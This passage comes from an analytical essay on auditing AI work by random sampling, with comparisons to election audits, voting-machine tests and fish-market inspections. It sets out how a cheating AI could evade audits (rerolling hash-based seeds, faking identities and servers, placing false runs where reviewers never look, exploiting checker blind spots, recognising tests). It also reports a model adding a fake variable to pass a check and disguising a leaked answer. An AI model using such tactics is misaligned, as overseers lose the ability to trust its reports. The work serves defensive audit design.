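A hundred draws would take a human official months of public meetings, but an AI could register a hundred versions for the same beacon value in seconds. The row for two draws also shows a weakness in Ohio's recount law, which required a county to count everything by hand only if two samples in a row found a mismatch. Even an honest county therefore got a second chance to miss an error.

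Repeated draws also weaken deterrence. Karamuk and colleagues consider a cheat who hides one bad item and cares only about average gains and losses. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain to make honesty the better choice. A cheat who can make five hidden draws is caught only if all five include the bad item. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the penalty has to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

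### One name for each audit

NoCherry addresses this by giving each audit a single name. Before the producer registers anything, the reviewer specifies the name, the producer's signing key and the servers that must issue receipts. Each server accepts only one list under a given name. The reviewer requires receipts for the same list from every server, so one honest server is enough to stop a second version. If the producer sends one version to some servers and another to the rest, neither gets a full set of receipts.

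The producer could still try to abandon a bad draw. It sees the beacon value when everyone else does, before the reviewer has received any receipts, so it could claim that a server had crashed and ask to start again under a new name. The reviewer therefore asks every server what it registered under the old name. If any server holds a list the producer signed, the audit uses that list, and the producer fails unless it supplies all the receipts and selected runs. The reviewer allows a new name only if every server answers and none has such a list. This is harsh on an honest producer when a server really does crash, because the audit fails and the producer can't retry.

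The protocol still depends on several things that the mathematics can't supply:

| What has to be true | What a cheat could do otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| The hash function and digital signatures are secure | Swap a file after the draw, or forge a receipt |
| Too few beacon operators conspire to reach the required minimum | Learn the sample before registering the list |
| At least one required server is honest and has an accurate clock | Register a list after the draw and backdate it, or register several under one name |
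| The producer has only one identity | Run several audits as different producers and show the best |
| The reviewer treats unrevealed items as failures | Withhold the bad runs |
| The list is complete | Leave the bad runs out |

Karamuk and colleagues concede that assuming one honest server comes close to assuming what they would like to prove. They leave identity to whoever runs the audit, since anyone can create new signing keys for free. In their planned use, each institution gets one place by invitation. An AI that can open accounts and rent servers could easily create false identities and set up servers that cooperate with it, so the reviewer should choose the servers, assign the AI's name, and refuse any receipt the AI offers under another name.

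### Seeds computed from the producer's own work

Hashing the finished work and using the hash as the seed appears to remove the need for dice, beacons and servers. Any change to the work would change the sample, and anyone could check the calculation. The cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced this idea in 1986 to turn interactive proofs into documents that people can check later. The prover hashes its own message to get the question that a checker would otherwise have chosen at random.

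If a hash of the work picks the audit sample, the AI can secretly draw as many samples as it likes. An AI with 30 false runs can change a space in a comment, hash the work again and see which 100 runs are picked. Each attempt has a 4% chance of missing all the false runs, so the AI needs about 25 attempts on average. Registering a name doesn't prevent this, because the AI can make all these attempts on its own computer before it contacts anyone.

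A larger sample would make the search harder, but the reviewer would have to check about 830 of the 1,000 runs to cut the AI's chance per attempt to one in a million billion billion. An AI that made a billion attempts a second would then need around 30 million years. Cryptographic proofs can reach such odds with far less checking because their encoding spreads a single lie over most of the places a checker might look.

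Even then, hashing can fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof system for verifying computations, built on the sum-check protocol. The system is secure when a checker asks fresh random questions. The paper shows that if the questions come from a hash instead, a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false statement, whichever hash function the designers choose.

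A real hash function is a short public program, so a prover can include it in the program whose output is being proved. The usual security argument doesn't account for this because it treats the hash function as a black box that gives unpredictable answers. The prover's program can compute the checker's question as it runs, and Khovratovich and colleagues used this to make a false claim pass. They also showed that for any program and any output, they can write a second program that computes exactly what the first does but has an accepted proof of the chosen output. A reviewer who knows only what a program computes therefore can't tell whether to trust the proof.

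How much this matters in practice is debatable. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on proof systems that researchers had designed to fail, but this one works on a system that was already in use. However, the main attack requires a specially written program. Khovratovich and colleagues also give versions in which the program doesn't depend on the cryptographic details, but these need either a very large program or extra assumptions that they consider reasonable. Most ordinary programs don't need to contain the hash function, though one that verifies earlier proofs of the same kind does.

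An AI has little room for this attack when a reviewer supplies a simple script and asks it to prove what the script outputs, but it has the freedom that the attack requires when it writes its own analysis script and then proves that the script ran correctly. The reviewer can remove the danger by choosing the questions at random after the AI has committed to the script and its claims, because the script can't calculate a random choice that hasn't been made yet.

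### What a very capable producer can predict or break

A capable AI gains most when a person chooses the sample by judgment. People who try to choose at random tend to spread their choices too evenly and avoid patterns, and an AI that has seen a reviewer's earlier choices may learn their habits. Even partly predicting the sample helps the AI. Suppose a fair draw would give each run a 10% chance of being picked, but the AI can find runs that the reviewer has only a 3% chance of picking. If it puts its 30 false runs there, the chance that the reviewer picks none of them rises from 4% to about 40%.

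Asking a language model to pick the numbers could be worse. The AI may have access to the same model, and could ask it thousands of times for 100 random numbers to see which ones rarely appear. If the reviewer's model is a copy of the AI, the two may tend to pick the same numbers.

Physical dice don't have patterns that an AI can study in this way, and a slightly uneven die does little harm because the AI would still have to guess 20 rolls. But an AI might be able to change the seed after the dice are rolled, for instance by tampering with the computer that turns it into a sample. People at the ceremony should therefore write down the digits and calculate the sample on separate machines.

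Hashes and beacons also depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for anyone to solve, including the producer. A producer that could find two files with the same hash could commit to both at once and reveal whichever suited the sample. If it could forge the beacon operators' joint signature, it could calculate future seeds.

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a reduced version of the encryption standard AES. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They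 said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement doesn't name the affected methods, so it is not evidence that anyone has broken SHA-256 or drand.

NoCherry's design allows for a different beacon, although the existing software accepts only drand. The hash only has to prevent substitutions until the reviewer has obtained the selected files. If someone breaks the hash function ten years later, the original reviewer's check remains sound, but outsiders can no longer rely on the old receipts alone.

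For the 1,000 runs, the reviewer can avoid cryptography. They can copy all the logs, store the copy where the AI can't reach it, and then throw three ten-sided dice to pick each run. Allowing for repeats, about 105 throws will select 100 different runs.

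## What a producer can foresee without knowing the sample

When a reviewer picks 100 of 1,000 runs at random, the AI can't predict which runs will be checked. It may still know how many runs the reviewer checks, how the reviewer checks them and what the last audit caught, since random selection doesn't hide these. The AI may also realize that a check is under way, but this helps it only if it can still change what it does.

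### Audits of finished work and tests of behavior

In an audit, the producer finishes the work before anyone draws the sample, so recognizing the check comes too late to affect how it does the work. If a scanner has misread a ballot, it doesn't help for its software to detect that officials have pulled that ballot to check it. A test is different because someone watches the producer work, so a producer that recognizes the test can behave well until it ends.

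People need tests because an audit covers only past work, so auditing 1,000 runs can't show how the AI will behave in its next project. Officials also rely on tests when they have no trustworthy record to audit, as with ballot-marking devices, where only the voter knows what they touched on the screen.

A reviewer who draws run 379 and repeats it from the saved code is auditing finished work. But asking the AI to repeat or explain that run can accidentally turn the audit into a test, because the AI then knows which run the reviewer is examining and can take special care over it. Even saved code might behave differently the second time, for instance by reading the date, so the reviewer should read the code as well as run it.

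### Testing voting machines before an election

American officials test voting machines before every election, a procedure called logic and accuracy testing. They mark a stack of ballots with known votes, feed it through each machine and check the totals. The practice began in the early 1900s with mechanical lever machines, according to *Improving the Security of United States Elections with Robust Optimization* (Crimmins, Halderman and Sturt, 2023). All fifty states require it, but *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Walker, Bajaj and colleagues, 2022) found that they differ greatly in how much, how openly and how rigorously they test.

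These tests can catch wrong settings if officials choose the ballots well. A common test stack gives the first candidate in each contest one vote, the second two, and so on. If a machine swaps the second candidate for president with the second candidate for senator, both still get two votes, so the totals look right. Crimmins and colleagues worked out the shortest stacks that expose every possible swap between candidates. For the 6,928 versions of the ballot that Michigan used in November 2022, these stacks needed only 1.2% more ballots on average than the existing ones.

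No number of test ballots can expose voting machine software that cheats only after the test is over. Crimmins and colleagues note that people sometimes call this a Volkswagen attack, after the cars whose software cut emissions only during emissions tests. Voting machine software could detect a test from the machine's clock or from the small number of votes.

### Tests on election day

Officials can remove those clues with a parallel test. They choose some voting machines at random on election day, keep them in a warehouse and enter a full day's votes from a script. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) describes how malware could evade this test too, by letting the machine work correctly until someone enters a prearranged signal that no tester would think of, such as an obscure write-in name. The attacker would then need accomplices to enter the signal at real polling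 places, and they might expose the plot.

Wallach prefers to test voting machines in polling places while people are voting. Auditors follow a script that imitates a voter, check that the printout matches, and keep it out of the ballot box. If a machine alters a share p of ballots regardless of who is voting, n tests have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of catching it. At p = 1%, 500 tests have a 99.3% chance, however many people vote. Wallach estimates that 52 two-person teams could run about 500 tests in Harris County, Texas, where voters cast 1.2 million ballots in 2018. Each team would do about six tests during two weeks of early voting and three on election day.

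Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, argue that no feasible number of tests is enough, because an attacker can choose which voters to cheat. They begin with an ideal case, in which auditors can check the printouts of randomly chosen real voters. In the median American jurisdiction, where 4,470 people voted in 2020, malware can move a margin by more than one percentage point by switching 23 votes. Auditors would have to check 546 printouts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 23.

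In practice, auditors can't watch real voters, so they invent test voters. Real voters differ in their choices, speed, language and font size, how often they change their minds, and whether they listen to the ballot or read it. Stark and Xie count 6.14 million combinations in a simplified election with three contests and 3.4 × 10^48 in a more realistic one. An attacker can target the kinds of voters that auditors are unlikely to simulate, such as those who take more than ten minutes. Voters who use the audio interface are an especially attractive target, because many of them can't check the printout.

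Auditors therefore need to know how common each kind of behavior is. If their script leaves out behavior that 0.5% of voters show, malware can alter only those voters' votes, and no number of tests will reveal it. Stark and Xie calculate that even in the simplified election, auditors would have to observe at least 1.65 million voters in detail to have a 95% chance of detecting changes to 0.5% of the votes. Very few jurisdictions have that many voters, and observing them so closely would violate the secret ballot.

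Wallach, replying to earlier drafts of this argument, objects that small elections are the worst case for testing and that the devices appeal mostly to large counties. He adds that old ballots, machine logs and usability experiments could provide a good enough model of voters. But he concedes that countywide tests protect small contests poorly. The city of Baytown cast about 9,000 of Harris County's 1.2 million ballots. If malware altered 400 of Baytown's ballots, 300 tests across the county would have a 10% chance of finding it.

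For such contests, Wallach suggests watching for an unusual number of voters who ask for a fresh ballot. Stark and Xie answer that nobody knows the normal number, which varies between elections.

The figure of 1.65 million is a worst case that allows for any pattern of behavior, so auditors might need less data if real voters' behavior is fairly regular. But Wallach doesn't show how accurate the model would be, and an attacker needs only one gap in it. Live tests could probably catch malware that cheats ordinary voters in a large contest, but they offer much less protection in small contests or to voters with unusual needs.

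### How often AI models recognize tests

AI developers test their models on staged tasks before releasing them. A model that recognizes the staging might behave better than it would in real use, so researchers have begun to measure how well models can tell they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise naturally. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the models achieved 76% to 89%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest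 model did better than the company's older ones.

These figures measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. They also depend on who wrote the transcripts. All the models tended to judge text by Claude models as more like real use, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

Other researchers look for signs of recognition inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones from the internal activity of six models, scoring above 70% on the same scale. But a classifier may find a difference that the model never uses.

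Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to examine Claude Mythos Preview just before it replied. The company first removed test scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the remaining replies, 7.6% showed signs that the model recognized a test, usually without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions inside the company, about 0.3% of replies showed such signs (seven of some 2,700). The comparison is imperfect because the tests often involved dramatic situations, such as an impending shutdown, while the coding sessions were mostly routine.

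In an earlier version of the model, Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing tests. That version became moderately more willing to help with harmful requests, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The tests had therefore made it look somewhat better than it was, at least on misuse.

When a model recognizes a test, the results can also become impossible to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested. Evaluators also need many times more tests if a model can keep its misbehavior very rare, an ability that *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) measures.

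An AI's work, unlike a vote, doesn't have to be secret, so its operator can often check real work instead of staging tasks. The operator can record the work and draw a sample afterwards, when it is too late for the AI to benefit from recognizing the check. By then any harm has already happened, so the operator still needs to test the AI before trusting it with work where one bad action could be disastrous.

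### What the AI can foresee in an audit

An AI that expects an audit can plan for it while it works, even if it can't predict the sample. Knowing the sampling rate helps it least, because the audit's guarantee already assumes that a cheat knows the rate. But if the AI writes many reports, it can cheat only on those with close results, such as 520 to 480, where it has a 12% chance of escaping detection in a sample of 100. The reviewer can respond by checking more runs when the margin is small. In this case, a sample of about 140 would reduce that chance to 5%.

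Knowing the checking method is more valuable. An AI that expects the reviewer to compare the results table with the logs can falsify both. Anthropic describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of automated script. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, apparently to satisfy an automatic check. In another episode, an earlier version accidentally saw the answer to a task and submitted it, but widened the stated margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Neither tactic depended on knowing which piece of work a reviewer would examine.

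The greatest danger comes from items that the reviewer never checks. Suppose the reviewer always skips 200 of the 1,000 runs because they are too expensive to repeat. If the AI puts its 30 false runs among those 200, it is certain to escape detection, even if the reviewer checks the other 800. If the reviewer repeats ten of the 200, chosen at random, the chance of drawing at least one false run rises from zero to 81%.

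The same problem arises if the reviewer audits only some of the AI's assignments. An AI might guess that someone will check a report meant for publication but not an internal memo. The reviewer can avoid this by choosing which assignments to audit only after the AI has delivered them all.

The AI can also learn from earlier audits. If a false run was in the sample and passed, the AI has found something that the reviewer misses. Suppose the AI includes one false run in each of ten reports, and the reviewer checks a random tenth of the runs each time. There is a 65% chance that the reviewer checks at least one of the false runs, and the AI then learns whether that kind of falsehood passes. If the reviewer objects, the AI can call the false run an honest mistake. The AI doesn't need a lasting memory for this if it can read its old files, or if its developer trains a later version on them.

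### Inspections of Chilean fish vendors

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a field experiment in Chile that shows how quickly people learn from inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In 2015, the fisheries agency let researchers decide when and where to send its inspectors. Inspectors who found hake on sale confiscated it and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings for a typical vendor.

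Fish vendors in Chile travel together around a circuit of street markets, setting up in different neighborhoods on different days. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekday and time each week, and 44 on an unpredictable one. They visited 34 of the 83 circuits twice a week and the other 49 once a week. Researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake, including fish that wasn't on display. The table shows how much each kind of inspection reduced the share of stalls that would sell hake, compared with the control group.

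| Kind of inspection | Reduction in stalls selling hake |
| --- | --- |
| Predictable schedule | 6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable schedule | 19 percentage points |
| Twice a week | 7 percentage points |
| Once a week | 16 percentage points |

The effect of predictable inspections was too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The difference between one and two visits a week was not significant (p = 0.28), so it is only weak evidence that more inspections can backfire. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that frequent visits taught vendors the inspectors' habits sooner. In their mathematical model, this disadvantage is temporary, and frequent inspections work better in the long run.

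Vendors adapted to where and when inspectors came. Some sold hake at the markets that inspectors didn't visit. In the second half of the month, vendors who had met inspectors on various weekdays cut their sales by nine percentage points more than those who had always met them at one market on the same weekday. The agency chose which markets to visit within each circuit, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomized ones.

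Other vendors exploited weaknesses in the inspection by hiding the fish in a cooler behind the stall, or by putting fresh hake on ice and saying they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were more lenient about frozen hake, although the ban covered that too. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks. After a fourth inspection, virtually all of them were. The shoppers found neither trick in control markets more than ten kilometers from any inspected circuit.

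### What random timing and changing methods can prevent

Vendors could avoid detection by moving sales to another day because a fish inspection, like a test, only catches what happens while it is under way. A vendor who sells hake on Tuesday leaves nothing for an inspector to find on Wednesday. In an audit of finished work, Tuesday's runs are still in the files on Wednesday, so the AI can't cheat where the audit won't look unless the reviewer excludes some work from the draw. The vendors' second trick is more worrying for audits, because a reviewer who always checks in the same way will keep missing the same things.

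| What the AI can foresee | Effect of random timing | Effect of changing methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a check will happen | Removes the advantage | None |
| The sampling rate | None | None |
| How the reviewer checks an item | None | Helps if the methods have different weaknesses |
| Which items the reviewer never checks | Helps only if the draw includes them | Helps if a new method can cover them |
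| What passed in earlier rounds | None | Makes some of the lessons useless |

Varying the sampling rate to make audits less predictable can also make them less likely to catch cheating. Suppose the reviewer checks 50 runs half the time and 150 the other half, instead of always checking 100. The average workload is the same, but an AI with 30 false runs now has an 11% chance of escaping detection instead of 4%. It escapes a sample of 50 about 21% of the time, which outweighs the benefit of the larger samples.

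Changing the method of checking works better. Suppose an AI has invented 30 runs and written matching logs, so that comparing the logs with the results table can't expose the invention. If the reviewer also repeats 20 of the 100 sampled runs, chosen at random, they have a 46% chance of repeating an invented one. They should choose those 20, like the sample itself, only after the AI has committed to the work. An AI that knows every method the reviewer might use can still look for errors that all those methods miss.

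The reviewer can also limit what the AI learns from each round. If they already hold a complete copy of the logs, they don't need to tell the AI which runs they checked or why any failed. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the reviewer drew the sample fairly, and an honest AI needs to hear about its mistakes to correct them. As a compromise, the reviewer can wait to publish the details until the AI has committed to the next round of work.

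A reviewer who keeps old work can also apply new methods to it. The Chilean inspectors could start searching coolers in October, but they couldn't go back and search the coolers as they were in September. A reviewer who learns to detect a new kind of false log can recheck every earlier report, and the AI can no longer change the logs it prepared for the old method.

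## Checkers whose mistakes can be exploited

Election auditors treat the hand reading of a ballot as correct, which is usually reasonable because they only have to see which oval the voter filled in. Checking an experiment is harder, and a reviewer can sample a falsified run, read its whole log and still pass it. If the AI knows which falsehoods the reviewer tends to pass, it can use only those.

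### The sampling formula with a miss rate

The miss rate, μ, is the chance that a checker who looks at a bad item passes it. Suppose that k of n runs are bad and the reviewer draws m runs. Each bad run has an m/n chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer then catches it with probability 1 − μ. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of catching at least one bad run is approximately:

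1 − (1 − (1 − μ) × m/n)^k

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 runs are bad, and the reviewer checks 100 but notices only one in five of the bad runs they examine. Each bad run then has a 2% chance of being caught, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A perfect reviewer would have a 99.6% chance. The table gives exact figures for a sample of 100.

| Bad runs | Perfect checker | Misses 60% | Misses 80% | Never notices this kind of error |
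| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 18% | 0% |
| 30 | 96% | 71% | 46% | 0% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 87% | 64% | 0% |

If the misses are independent, the reviewer can make up for them by checking more runs. With 30 bad runs among 1,000 and an 80% miss rate, the reviewer would need to check about 475 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if only one run is bad, checking all 1,000 gives a 20% chance of catching it. Unlike a full count in an election, checking every run therefore doesn't reliably show whether any are bad.

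A larger sample does not help in the last column, and reviewers may not know that they belong there. Suppose two reviewers each miss 80% of ordinary errors. One is careless and has a 20% chance of noticing any error. The other always catches one kind of error and never notices four other kinds. If a report contains 50 honest mistakes, ten of each kind, the second reviewer can catch only ten of them and has a 65% chance of drawing at least one of those ten. The careless reviewer has a 64% chance of catching at least one mistake, so a test on ordinary mistakes would rate the two about equally. But an AI that knows which kinds the second reviewer misses can limit all 50 falsehoods to those kinds, and that reviewer will find none of them even after reading every log.

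### What human and AI reviewers miss

Having each reviewer check the same work again can tell the two apart. The careless one will find different errors the second time, while the one with blind spots will find the same ones. AI reviewers seem closer to the one with blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors.

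Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. One paper, for instance, no longer had its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. An AI that leaves out its failed runs relies on checkers overlooking omissions like these. The reviewer can partly correct for this weakness by listing beforehand what every log and report must contain, so that a missing item is easy to notice.

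Other experiments confirm that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)*, GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type of error inserted into astrophysics papers and 80% of another. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* describes tests on short programs with one bug each. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run. When the bugs broke a convention of a specialist field, such as the rule for when an aircraft needs maintenance, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Rates this extreme are unsurprising because each test used only five programs, but an AI that wants to cheat needs to find only one kind of error that the checker misses.

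A checker's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when a sentence in the prompt told them to verify the paper they were reviewing.

Like the voters who overlooked altered printouts, human experts also miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw. *FLAWS* (2025) notes that reviewers in controlled studies sometimes recommended accepting papers with major errors.

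Letting the checker run the work helps, but the checker can still accept much of the wrong work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes written by AI agents. The models could write and run their own tests. Of the changes, 55 were wrong in ways that the usual tests missed but stricter tests caught. The most capable model accepted 67% of these wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting. The true miss rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes it is debatable whether the task required the behavior that the stricter test checked.

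With a 45% miss rate and 30 bad runs, a sample of 100 would still have about an 82% chance of exposing at least one bad run. But these code changes contained ordinary mistakes, not ones chosen to get past a reviewer.

### Comparing repeated runs against a fixed threshold

A reviewer who repeats a run can use a measurement instead of judgment, accepting the run if the new output is close enough to the reported one. Some tolerance is necessary because a language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for variation between honest runs can also hide harmful changes, as Jin and colleagues found with rounding errors.

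Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, measured how serious this problem can be. A language model answered general-knowledge questions as the first step of a small AI pipeline. To check a reported answer, a program asked the model the same question again and converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. It then calculated the distance between the reported answer's list and those of the new ones.

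Alimoğlu chose a threshold of 0.608 using 15 questions and tested it on 15 others. The check accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. On those results alone, the check would seem nearly perfect.

The program failed when the producer gave a confident, false answer to the right question. Although the program repeated the question five times and used the median distance, 27 of 29 fabrications passed. One fabrication reversed the order of two Civil War battles and swapped their dates, yet was only 0.115 away from a correct answer. The distance was small because the program measured whether two texts were about the same thing, and both were about the same battles.

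More repetitions didn't help. With a single repetition, 26 of the 29 fabrications had passed. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the distance, but if the true distance is below the threshold, the added precision only makes the program more likely to accept the answer.

The threshold was so loose because it had to allow for the questions on which honest answers varied most, although honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart. Alimoğlu therefore tried a separate threshold for each run. The program measured the distances among its own five new answers, and accepted the reported answer only if its median distance from those five was no more than their average distance from one another plus one standard deviation.

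| What the producer submitted | Correct verdicts, fixed threshold | Correct verdicts, threshold set per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An honest answer | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| An answer to another question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| A false answer to the right question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| A false answer designed to pass the fixed threshold | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| A false answer designed to pass the per-run threshold | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

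The best fixed threshold that accepted every honest answer would have caught nine of the 29 fabrications, and it could be chosen only by someone who already knew the results. The per-run threshold also makes it harder for the producer to tailor an answer to pass, because it depends on answers that the program collects only after the producer has committed to its own. The per-run threshold still accepted a third of the simple fabrications, including the one about the battles. With three repetitions instead of five, it rejected three of 15 honest answers.

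The percentages come from one small pipeline with one measure of similarity, so they may not carry over to other work. But extra samples didn't help because repetition can't correct a measurement that doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones, and that limit applies more generally.

### AI graders and answers that please them

A producer can discover a checker's blind spots without intending to deceive anyone. If a developer trains an AI on a grader's verdicts, training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including work it accepts by mistake.

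Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on grade-school mathematics. A model answered each question several times, graded its own answers without seeing the correct one, and then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. In the main experiment, the grader accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after, but the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead did not inflate the acceptance rate.

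Graders from other developers were vulnerable to the same answers. A panel of three graders from different model families passed an answer only if all three accepted it, yet it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and 65% on average across three runs. Training a model to satisfy the whole panel raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel passed from 41% to 73%. A larger grader that played no part in the training also accepted more of them.

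Zhou kept the models' accuracy low by preventing them from writing out their reasoning. When they could write it out, they were right at least three-quarters of the time, and the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. A model that rarely makes mistakes has few wrong answers to disguise, so the danger is greatest when the work is near the limit of what the AI can do, which is also when a reviewer most needs a reliable check.

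An AI can exploit a grader even without training. In another of Zhou's experiments, a model wrote 16 versions of each program and the grader picked the one it rated highest. The share of programs the grader accepted was then 59 percentage points higher than the share that worked, compared with 20 points when the model wrote only one version. The share that worked barely changed. An AI with a copy of the reviewer's model could make this selection privately before committing to its work.

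The one effective repair Zhou found was to make the grader write down its own answer before judging the one it saw. The grader accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own first. This works only if the grader can solve the problem and the task has a final answer that either matches or doesn't, which an essay or a research design lacks. It also made the smallest grader worse at judging code. A reviewer who repeats an experiment could likewise record their own result before looking at the AI's.

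### A test of people who audit AI safety research

A research project has many more places for an error than a mathematics problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can audit whole projects. Their 25 auditors carried out 104 audits of 22 AI safety projects, 12 of which contained deliberate flaws. For each audit, the auditor had 90 minutes and a detailed record of the project, and could use AI assistance and run experiments.

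The auditors rated how likely each project was to contain deliberate flaws. On the pairwise measure that Li and colleagues used for recognizing tests, audits of flawed projects had higher ratings than audits of sound ones 59% of the time. The 95% interval, 37% to 77%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they had the chance, and partly identified one in another 9%.

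The best AI auditors did somewhat better than the human auditors, although they could not run experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74 on the same scale, where guessing would score 0.5, and fully identified 26% of the flaws. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and fully identified 32%. With so few projects, these leads could be due to chance. One person produced all the flawed projects, so the results don't measure how often auditors would miss flaws in general.

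### False alarms when cheating is rare

Checkers also object to correct work. In the study of code reviewers, the models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. At that rate, an honest report would draw about nine objections in a sample of 100 runs. The reviewer couldn't reject every report that drew an objection, so they would have to investigate each objection, and an AI could dismiss an objection to a real falsehood as another false alarm.

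The problem gets worse if few projects contain deliberate flaws. Suppose 1% do, and auditors flag every project they rate at least 50% likely to be flawed. In Shenoy and colleagues' data, auditors gave such a rating in 30 of the 55 audits of flawed projects and 17 of the 49 audits of sound ones. At those rates, among 10,000 projects, they would flag about 55 of the 100 flawed projects and about 3,435 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 1.6% of the flagged projects would be flawed, barely more than the 1% of all projects.

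| Rating that triggers a flag | Flawed projects flagged, out of 100 | Sound projects flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 82 | 7,273 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55 | 3,435 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 22 | 2,020 | 1.1% |

Demanding a higher rating discards correct flags along with false ones, so it doesn't solve the problem. If auditors still flagged 55% of flawed projects, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 35% to about 0.6% for half of the flags to be correct. They would need to test hundreds of sound projects to establish a rate that low.

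The calculation assumes that auditors would behave the same way if flaws were rare. Shenoy and colleagues told the auditors that half of the projects were flawed. Auditors who expected flaws in only 1% would probably raise fewer flags and might also miss more flaws.

A reviewer can avoid part of this problem by looking for errors that matter, whatever caused them. A falsely reported run undermines the conclusion whether the AI invented it or made a mistake, so the reviewer can correct the report without proving intent. The reviewer needs to tell cheating from error only when deciding whether to trust the AI with further work.

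### Adding checkers with different weaknesses

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second misses exactly the same errors as the first, together they still miss 20%. The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends on how much their misses overlap.

AI checkers have a lot in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

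n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The figure measures how much separate information they provide, not how often their majority will be right.

Better judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy on one set of questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* reached a similar result with another panel, which did not do meaningfully better than its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found shared errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge.

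Using models from several companies is therefore not enough. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. A weaker checker may be more useful for raising objections that someone else investigates than for casting an equal vote.

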